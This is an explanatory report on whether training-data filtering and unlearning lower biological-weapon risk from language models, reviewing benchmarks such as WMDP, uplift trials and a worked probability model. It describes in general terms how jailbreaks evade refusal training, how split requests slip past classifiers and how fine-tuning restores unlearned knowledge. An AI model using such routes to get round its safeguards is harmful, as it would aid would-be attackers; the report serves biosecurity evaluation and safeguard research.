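# Whether filtering training data or unlearning lowers biological risk when AI's help comes from reasoning

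## How models acquire hazardous knowledge and how developers try to remove it

Large language models learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, including a great deal of biology. Nearly all of that biology is useful to students, doctors and researchers, but a small part could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers try to keep that part out of a model in two ways. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen documents, or chosen words within documents, from the training text before training begins, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning alters a model after training so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge.

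Filtering and unlearning both target hazardous knowledge, meaning specialised facts that would help a person cause biological harm. They may not reduce a capable model's general skill at planning a project and troubleshooting, which means finding out why a procedure failed and deciding what to change. How much protection the two methods give therefore depends on whether a would-be attacker lacks the facts or the skill, and on whether the removed facts stay removed.

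According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic called its decision to add such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 precautionary. Test results had improved enough that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific education.

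### From raw text to a reasoning model

A language model consists of layers of simple numerical units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths, called parameters or weights, store what the model has learned. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

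A model can learn biology without anyone deliberately teaching it. Anthropic lists scientific papers, books and online discussions among the training text, and models learn virology and genetic engineering from them along with everything else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models capabilities more or less indiscriminately. A model can learn something from very little text. They note that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents with a few scattered French phrases, and researchers could still get basic French out of it. Anyone who wants to filter a subject therefore has to account for stray passages as well as textbooks.

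Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. According to Rathi and Radford, post-training mostly brings out what the model already learned in pretraining, in a form that people can use.

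A reasoning model has had extra training of this second sort, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. It learns to write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on coffee. Coffee presumably appeared in both models' training text, so the first model's mistake probably didn't come from a missing fact. The same report attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to computing power used while a model answers, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and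 more pretraining. Developers filter pretraining text before either of these stages.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the other resources they have, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift similarly, as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. This definition includes good uses, though safety researchers mostly ask whether the change creates or amplifies a risk.

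Uplift is the difference between how people perform with and without AI, so measuring it requires a control group. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours, some with access to several language models and others with only the internet. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, the other also had a Claude model without its safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), people attempted a common but complex laboratory procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

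The benefit of removing knowledge from a model depends on what people could find without the model. Removing a fact that a quick search turns up protects little, even if the fact looks alarming, because a model that supplies it adds little uplift. Removal can protect more when the knowledge is scattered, hard to find or hard for a novice to recognise as relevant.

### Where each safeguard acts

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, set out three options for a developer worried about a dangerous capability: prevent it from developing during pretraining, remove it afterwards, or leave it in place and restrict access to it. The usual way to prevent it is to filter the training data, using keyword lists or small models that classify text. Rathi and Radford report that most leading laboratories do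 some basic filtering. Developers have to choose what to filter out before training, and properly correcting a bad choice means training again. A less common preventive technique confines the unwanted knowledge to a small group of parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them before release. This produces two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it.

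*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces unlearning to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection rules, which raised the question of what a company should do with a model after a person demands the deletion of their data. Data can't be deleted from a model like a row from a database, because training spreads the influence of each document across the weights. The cleanest remedy, which researchers call the gold standard, is to train a new model from scratch without the data. Filtering in effect does this from the start. Because retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, most unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights, typically by disrupting how the model processes hazardous text while preserving how it processes ordinary text.

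Bogen and colleagues also distinguish two goals of unlearning. Removal takes away the effect of particular training data, and suppression stops a certain kind of content from appearing in the output. The distinction is awkward for biology, where the target is a whole area of competence that no list of documents defines exactly. The researchers point out that a developer can drop a given paper on designing viruses from a dataset but cannot do the same for a general concept, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many sources. Even the gold standard guarantees only that certain documents had no influence on the model, without guaranteeing any limit on what it can write.

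Refusal training and deployment classifiers belong to the third option, and both leave the hazardous knowledge in the model. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model, through examples and human ratings, to decline requests for help with weapons. Users can get around it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to evade the training. Deployment classifiers are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes back. Anthropic's run in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its list of biological safeguards that a malicious user may get past such screening by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps, and that a strict filter may block legitimate scientists.

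### WMDP and its stand-ins

To tell whether removal has worked, researchers need to test for the knowledge they meant to remove, but a direct test of weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Most public research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to build.

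Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, expert knowledge such as advanced virology, and actual instructions for weapons. The WMDP questions cover only the expert knowledge, as a proxy for the weapons instructions. Each question tests something that comes before the dangerous knowledge, lies close to it, or forms one component of it, on the theory that a model without the expert knowledge will also lack most of the instructions. For biology and chemistry, two further experts checked every question for sensitive content. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them to test the theory. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for using the public questions as proxies, but it comes from one small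 model and one unlearning method.

Every WMDP-Bio question has four options, so a model that guesses on all 1,273 will score about 25%, give or take a point or two. A model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. By this formula, Zephyr-7B's original score of 63.7% corresponds to knowing about half of the answers, and the 82.2% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4 to knowing about three quarters. The formula can overstate what a model knows because it assumes random guessing, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46%.

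WMDP mainly tests knowledge, and its designers, Li and colleagues, treated reasoning as a separate ingredient from the beginning. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires.

### The forget domain and the retain domain

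Ruining a model is an easy way to lower its WMDP-Bio score to 25%. So every removal experiment has a forget domain, the subject the model is meant not to know, and a retain domain, everything it is meant to keep. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) gives unlearning the same two-part goal. Researchers choose different forget domains, partly because small experimental models are too weak to show much dangerous capability. Rathi and Radford chose medicine for that reason. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which train on the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of on prose.

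| Study | Method | Forget domain | Retain domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Unlearning | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge and fluent conversation |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | General knowledge, including school and college biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering | Medicine | Biology and other non-medical subjects |
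| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering | Viral proteins | Non-viral proteins |

Removal can fail by leaving hazardous knowledge in the model or by damaging knowledge the model should keep. In the first case, a filter may have missed documents, or an unlearned model may have stopped giving right answers while its weights still hold the information. Barez and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought unlearned knowledge back. Restoration is the general term for the return of removed knowledge, whether through further training or through text supplied to the model.

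Unlearning may also remove knowledge that developers want to keep, and an average score can hide the loss. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its college biology score fell by about five points. Its score in introductory virology, which medical students and public health workers have good reason to ask about, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would yield.

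### Why open weights make removal attractive

Users of a closed model send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, so the developer can run classifiers on both, suspend accounts, and patch or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model, and that users can strip its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. Maiwald and colleagues observe that whoever runs the model can leave out the deployment classifier. Refusal training is built into the weights, but cheap fine-tuning undoes it. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models lag behind closed ones by six to twelve months.

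Under these conditions, keeping a model ignorant of hazardous material is an appealing safeguard, because removing the other safeguards does not expose any hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filtering experiments around this idea, reasoning that an attacker would find it much harder to draw out knowledge a model had never learned than knowledge that later training had only suppressed.

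Li and colleagues had mainly closed models in mind. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can apply unlearning again before deploying each new version, and it can reserve the original model, with its hazardous knowledge intact, for vetted users such as virologists. Even a successful jailbreak of the public version would then extract little hazardous knowledge. The developer cannot reapply unlearning to a downloaded copy, so the safeguard has to withstand whatever the new owner does to the model. Much of the research on open models is therefore about tamper resistance, which is how much further training a safeguard survives.

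## The argument that removing knowledge misses the danger

Even a safeguard that survived unlimited further training would protect little if the knowledge it took out was never what an attacker most needed. Critics of filtering and unlearning suspect that this is true of biology. A novice attempting a difficult laboratory project may find most of the facts online and then get stuck. A model that can plan the work and diagnose failures might help that person almost as much after a developer has removed every hazardous document. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

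1. Most of the uplift from a model comes from planning and troubleshooting.
2. Planning and troubleshooting are general skills, which a model learns from harmless material.
3. Removing hazardous documents leaves those skills intact.
4. The model or its user can infer any missing facts, put them back through training, or look them up.

Therefore, removing hazardous knowledge lowers biological risk only a little.

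A commenter replying to O'Brien's online summary of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments relied mainly on premise 4. The commenter argued that a model that had never read about bombs might still work out how to build one from general physics and chemistry if a user described the effect without using the word. In the commenter's view, a developer could prevent this only by removing all of physics and chemistry or by damaging the model's reasoning, because the abilities needed to reconstruct hazardous knowledge also make the model useful. The commenter conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention, but suggested that news stories, fiction and ordinary science might contain enough scattered pieces to make the reconstruction easy.

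### What would make each premise false

Premise 1, that most uplift comes from planning and troubleshooting, is false if novices mostly lack information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this possibility some support, saying that models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches would. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a paper by Los Alamos researchers, states that the main barrier for an untrained person is more often skill than knowledge.

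The premise is also false if the main barrier is tacit knowledge, the practical expertise that people usually build only through hands-on work, and models can't convey it. Neither a model's facts nor its reasoning would then add much. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments exaggerate this barrier. The experts Righetti (2025) interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* disagreed widely about it. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known pathogen outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could do it with online courses. Controlled trials are the best way to find out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from those published so far that models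 help much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

Premise 2 treats troubleshooting as a general skill, which is partly right. Anyone who has learned to change one thing at a time and compare the result with a control can do so with a virus or a broken boiler. But an experienced virologist also knows how particular procedures tend to fail, and if most problems require such knowledge, the premise is false. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol. All the models tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

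It is hard to say what those scores imply for premise 2. The answers may have been in the models' training data, in which case troubleshooting depends partly on specialised text that a filter could catch. Righetti reports the suggestion that such information can't have been very obscure. Or the models may have reasoned their way to the most likely option. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, say its biology questions test the knowledge needed to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, among other things, so removing what WMDP-Bio covers should remove at least some troubleshooting ability.

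Premise 3 is false if removal damages general skill as well as hazardous knowledge. The narrow filters that O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic tested did no noticeable damage to general capabilities. This is usually seen as an advantage of filtering, but it also supports the objection. A much broader filter could make premise 3 false, but it would also remove knowledge needed for legitimate biology.

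Premise 4 offers three ways to recover missing facts, and each can fail:

- **Inference** fails where people learned a fact by experiment and nothing else in the training text implies it. If capable models simply filled the gaps, filtering should work less well on larger models, but Rathi and Radford found that it worked better as they scaled up to 1.8 billion parameters. Those are small models by current standards.
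- **Retraining** fails if the attacker can't get the data, the computing power or the expertise. For protein models, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.
- **Looking things up** fails if no accessible text contains the fact, or if neither the user nor the model realises that it is needed. When someone does supply the text, filtering offers no defence: O'Brien reports that filtered models could still use harmful knowledge placed in the prompt.

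The conclusion needs all four premises. If novices mostly lack facts, removal is aimed at the right target. If removal weakens troubleshooting, whether because troubleshooting depends on hazardous documents or for some other reason, the model loses skill too. If the facts stay missing, a person may still fail even with a model that plans very well. Premise 4 would be enough alone if recovering every fact took no time, money or competence, since the model would then be as dangerous as before. In practice recovery takes some mixture of the three, and the other premises are needed to argue that this hardly matters because the model mainly contributes something other than facts.

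### Three claims about reasoning and knowledge

"The danger is in the reasoning" can mean at least three different things:

- Reasoning suffices without specialised knowledge.
- Reasoning multiplies the value of knowledge.
- Reasoning can obtain the knowledge.

Assessments don't always separate knowledge from reasoning. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) groups WMDP-Bio and two other benchmarks under the heading of hazardous knowledge and reasoning, although WMDP mainly tests knowledge.

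Removing knowledge from a model would be pointless if the model could work out the missing facts, or do without them, by reasoning. That seems unlikely for biology in general, because a clever person who knew no virology could not deduce how a particular virus behaves in a particular cell. It is more plausible for the parts of a project that resemble any other project, such as drawing up a schedule or noticing that two steps are in the wrong order.

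If reasoning multiplies the value of knowledge, removing knowledge still helps. A good planner gets further than a poor one with the same facts, so losing them hurts the good planner more. On this view, better reasoning makes each hazardous document more dangerous, which is a reason to filter.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tested how knowledge and reasoning combine. They fine-tuned copies of small general-purpose models, with seven or eight billion parameters, on worked mathematics problems, which trains reasoning without teaching science. They also compiled short lists of relevant facts from the reasoning traces of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and put these in the prompt. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Meta's Llama model scored 29% with only the facts it came up with itself.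 Reasoning training alone raised this to 36%, the supplied facts alone to 44%, and the two together to 54%. The supplied facts therefore added about 15 points to the original model's score and nearly 18 to the score of the model trained to reason.

On LabBench, a set of biology research questions, the supplied facts helped less than on GPQA, but reasoning training alone hardly helped. Llama's score rose from 34% to 35% with reasoning training, to 42% with the supplied facts, and to 46% with both. These results count against the claim that reasoning suffices, at least for small models answering exam questions. They don't show exactly how much knowledge the models lacked, because a list of only the relevant facts also hints at how to solve the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have already learned some of the facts but failed to recall them.

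The claim that reasoning can obtain the knowledge is the most serious of the three for filtering and unlearning, and it too covers several abilities. A model might infer a fact from others, plan a search that finds it, or recall something it had stored but would otherwise have overlooked. Li, Liu and colleagues found good evidence of recall. When they tested Alibaba's Qwen model and its mathematics-trained copy on individual facts, the two scored about the same (72% and 73%). But when they gave the original the facts that the copy had mentioned in its reasoning, the original's score on a broad exam rose from 59% to 64%. Reasoning training had apparently made the copy better at recalling relevant facts that both models knew.

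Unlearning may leave the facts in a model's weights, and better reasoning could help the model recall them. Filtering leaves nothing to recall if it removes every relevant document from the training data.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how much depends on which of these claims is true. All the inputs below are invented, and only the comparisons are of interest. Suppose that

success = *k* × *r*,

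where *k* is the chance that a person has the facts a project needs, and *r* is the chance that they solve the problems that arise. Someone working alone has *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, and so succeeds with probability 0.10. A full AI model raises *k* to 0.9 and *r* to 0.5, which gives 0.45. The uplift is the difference, 0.35.

If a developer removes the hazardous facts but leaves the model's skill intact, the person must again find the facts unaided, so *k* returns to 0.5 while *r* stays at 0.5. Success falls to 0.25, and the uplift falls by 57% to 0.15.

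| Situation | *k* | *r* | Success | Share of uplift gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | n/a |
| Full model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Facts removed, skill intact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Facts removed, troubleshooting weaker | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Facts removed, search available | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 7% |

Premises 1 to 3 can all hold here without the conclusion following. A model that supplied only skill would add 0.15 to the person's chances, and one that supplied only facts would add 0.08 (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, less the 0.10 they had already). Together these make up 0.23 of the total uplift of 0.35. The other 0.12 appears only when the person has both the facts and the skill, so removing the facts eliminates it along with the 0.08, a loss of 0.20. Because the two ingredients multiply, most of the uplift can come from reasoning even when removing knowledge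 would eliminate most of it.

Better reasoning doesn't change this very much. If the model solved every problem (*r* = 1), the person would succeed with probability 0.90 if the model had the facts and 0.50 if it didn't. Removing the facts would still eliminate half of the uplift.

Two changes to the inputs greatly affect the result. If troubleshooting also needs the hazardous facts, so that premise 2 is false, removal lowers *r* as well. With *r* at 0.3, success is 0.15 and removal eliminates 86% of the uplift. If premise 4 holds and a search tool raises *k* back to 0.85, success is 0.425 and the same filter eliminates only 7%.

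The effect of removal also depends on what the user already knows. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They suggest that experts mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Suppose someone already has most of the facts, with *k* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2 when working alone. The full model takes them from 0.16 to 0.45, and the model without the facts takes them to 0.40, so removal eliminates only 17% of the uplift.

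### What the multiplication assumes

The largest assumption in these calculations is that *k* and *r* can change independently. There are at least three reasons to doubt it.

People who find the facts by themselves are probably more able and determined than people who don't, and so also better at solving problems. Righetti discusses the same difficulty in estimating whether someone who had succeeded in the laboratory would also succeed at the practical side of an attack. The estimate should use the chance of practical success among people who have already managed the laboratory work, which is likely to be higher than the chance for people in general. Multiplying the probabilities of each step as if they were independent therefore tends to underestimate the chance of success.

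In the worked example, this favours the objection. After removal, only the half who could find the facts unaided have them. If that half solve their problems with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, the overall probability of success is 0.35, and removal eliminates 29% of the uplift instead of 57%. If they do so with probability 0.9, the overall probability is 0.45 and removal eliminates none of the uplift, because everyone who needed the model to supply the facts would have failed even with them.

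The need for facts in troubleshooting has the opposite effect, as the 86% case shows. Reasoning also affects *k* directly. If stronger reasoning helps a model recall, infer or find facts, *k* can rise again when a developer leaves *r* alone, and the gap between 57% and 7% may close as models improve. Only experiments on models with the knowledge removed can show which effect is largest.

The formula also covers only facts and problem-solving. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a longer chain, from a malicious intention through an idea and biological data to a living organism and its release. Adding a stage that the AI doesn't affect, such as a one-in-ten chance of obtaining the materials, makes every success figure in the table ten times smaller but doesn't change the percentages, so removal eliminates the same share of a smaller danger. However, Li and colleagues point out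 that some knowledge helps people get past shortages of equipment and materials, so removing it lowers the chances at that stage too. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in the journal *Health Security*, models a chain of independent steps and finds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an attacker most. Removing facts therefore protects most if finding them becomes the hardest step.

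Finally, *k* treats facts as something a person either has or lacks, but a missing fact often only delays a project. Delay matters because people give up. Righetti estimates, from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, that of those willing to spend one month on such a project, about 32% would persist for three months and 16% for six. If a gap in the model's knowledge stretched a three-month project to six, about half of the people still trying at three months would quit before the end. The formula would show no protection as long as the fact could eventually be found.

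## What trials and tests show about where the help comes from

Premise 1 is that most of a model's uplift comes from planning and troubleshooting. Testing it requires measuring how much better people do with a model and finding out which kind of help made the difference. Several trials have measured the improvement, but they provide only suggestive evidence about its source.

### Novices in a laboratory

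*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. One group could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for hazardous biology.

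Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a gene therapy virus as a stand-in. Staff taught them laboratory safety but no biology. Each task had only a stated objective, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, so they had to plan and troubleshoot for themselves.

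The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance alone would give a result at least this favourable to the model group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. They calculate that with completion rates as low as those observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

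Other measures slightly favour the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all the tasks. It estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a considerable help.

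### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that lab work requires tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

A later analysis of the same trial complicates this. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went back through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* concentrates on a step of the DNA assembly task that involves no laboratory work. Participants had the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and had to work out which pieces would fit together and by what method.

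The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested extra pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count. It may be lower, because the people who chose correctly may have been the more careful workers, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway.

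This matters for premise 1 because choosing the pieces is a planning problem. Everyone had the sequences, but the hard part was working out what followed from them, and the models often got it wrong. In cell culture, participants readily obtained usable step-by-step instructions, which are also plentiful in textbooks and online. So in this trial the models seem to have been most useful for conveying well-documented procedure and least useful for planning, roughly the opposite of premise 1. The pattern is only suggestive, since the tasks also differed in difficulty and in how long people had for them.

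This pattern may not hold for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. If the improvement is mainly in planning, premise 1 could be truer of current models than of the ones Active Site tested.

Troubleshooting also covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to recognise common failures, such as contamination or a low yield, takes weeks to months, and the remedies are published. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires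 only the basic skills.

If they are right, much of the troubleshooting a novice needs is knowing documented remedies, which filtering could in principle remove from the training data. But a narrow filter would leave them in, because contamination and low yields also spoil harmless experiments, and the documents that explain these problems are ordinary biology.

### Two laboratory pilots

The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, compared five people who had OpenAI's o1 with five who had only the internet. Participants could make two attempts at a three-day procedure to make bacteria produce a human protein. Three people in the o1 group and one in the internet group finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, the counts were four and three. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people in the o1 group and two in the internet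 group.

With groups this small, one person's luck can change the result. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups, since a model might have given the same kind of help. The researchers describe the results only as consistent with uplift. Their observations are more informative than the counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 version largely fixed this, though some users found that its long answers slowed them down.

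Anthropic ran a similar pilot in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so there was little room for a model to help. These three laboratory studies, counting Active Site's trial, all used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Novices at a computer

Models helped far more on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked through eight sets of difficult biology problems. Access to several models raised their overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's widely quoted figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models.

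On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions written for experts, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Novices with models beat experts without AI on both tests, where the experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

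Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. Novices seem to have missed some of the models' help by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers, and the same may have happened in Active Site's laboratory.

One of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem, comes closest in these trials to separating knowledge from reasoning, because the researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on. Novices did no better with the models (53.4%) than without them (58.2%). The researchers suspect that providing the paper changed the task from finding literature to reading it. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding the right information, which would count against premise 1.

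One task is limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers had not given the models the paper, so participants who relied on a model may have been working from worse information than the paper in front of them. The researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some of the models refused to answer.

Other evidence from the same study supports premise 1. The researchers used language models to classify participants' written answers, without showing the models which group each answer came from. Corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common among people with AI, while independent research was about equally common in both groups. The researchers conclude that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. But the 37-point estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 6 to 67, and only 12% of participants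 named catching errors as the most useful help, compared with 35% for explanations of concepts and 25% for finding information.

Anthropic's trials of bioweapon planning, described earlier, have the same ambiguity. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. A plan can fail because its writer didn't know something or because the steps don't fit together, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

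### Improving a method by experiment

Exam questions have known answers, which a model may already have read. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio avoided this problem by asking a model for something that didn't yet exist. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to improve a routine method for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten variations, scientists tested them, and the next prompt included the best results. The scientists gave no advice. For getting the DNA into the bacteria, the model made 13 suggestions in a single round.

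The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. Five rounds of learning from results improved the joining step 2.6-fold. The single round without feedback to the model produced a simple change in how to handle the cells, which alone gave a 36-fold improvement. So most of the gain came from a good list of ideas and a laboratory willing to try them all, and fairly little came from troubleshooting in the usual sense.

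The joining step is still good evidence of reasoning beyond recall. The model combined two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in a laboratory method, and removing either one made the method worse. But scientists had already studied how both proteins behave, and a model that had never read about them would have been very unlikely to propose them. This fits better with the view that reasoning multiplies the value of knowledge than with the view that reasoning can replace it.

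OpenAI didn't ask human biologists to attempt the same improvement, so the experiment measures what a model can do but doesn't measure uplift. A novice may also not need this kind of help, because someone following an established procedure needs it to work before they need it to be more efficient.

### Recall tests and troubleshooting tests

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most research on filtering and unlearning relies on tests of the model alone. The usual test, WMDP-Bio, mainly measures recall, and does so imperfectly. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest option, which by the guessing formula given earlier is the same score it would get if it knew 28% of the answers. A model that knows no biology but recognizes patterns in how people write exam questions could therefore appear to have kept a fair amount of hazardous knowledge, and a filter that worked could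 appear to have failed.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They made a corrected subset by removing questions that a model could answer through such shortcuts, and they made a fill-in version, known as a cloze test. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, the model gets all four options and can compare them to find the odd one out. In the cloze version, it gets only the question, and the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each option as the continuation. The most probable option counts as its answer. The cloze version has to leave out questions that make no sense without their options, such as those asking which of several statements is true.

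Both corrections make WMDP-Bio a better test of recall, but it still doesn't test whether a model can help someone whose experiment has failed.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test comes closer. Its questions describe practical problems in virology laboratories. In the version used in the novice study, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement and no others. Guessing true or false for each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below expert level on this test to comfortably above it within a year.

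These scores show that models are good at answering troubleshooting questions. But like the scores on the Gryphon Scientific questions, they don't show whether the models reason their way to an answer or remember it.

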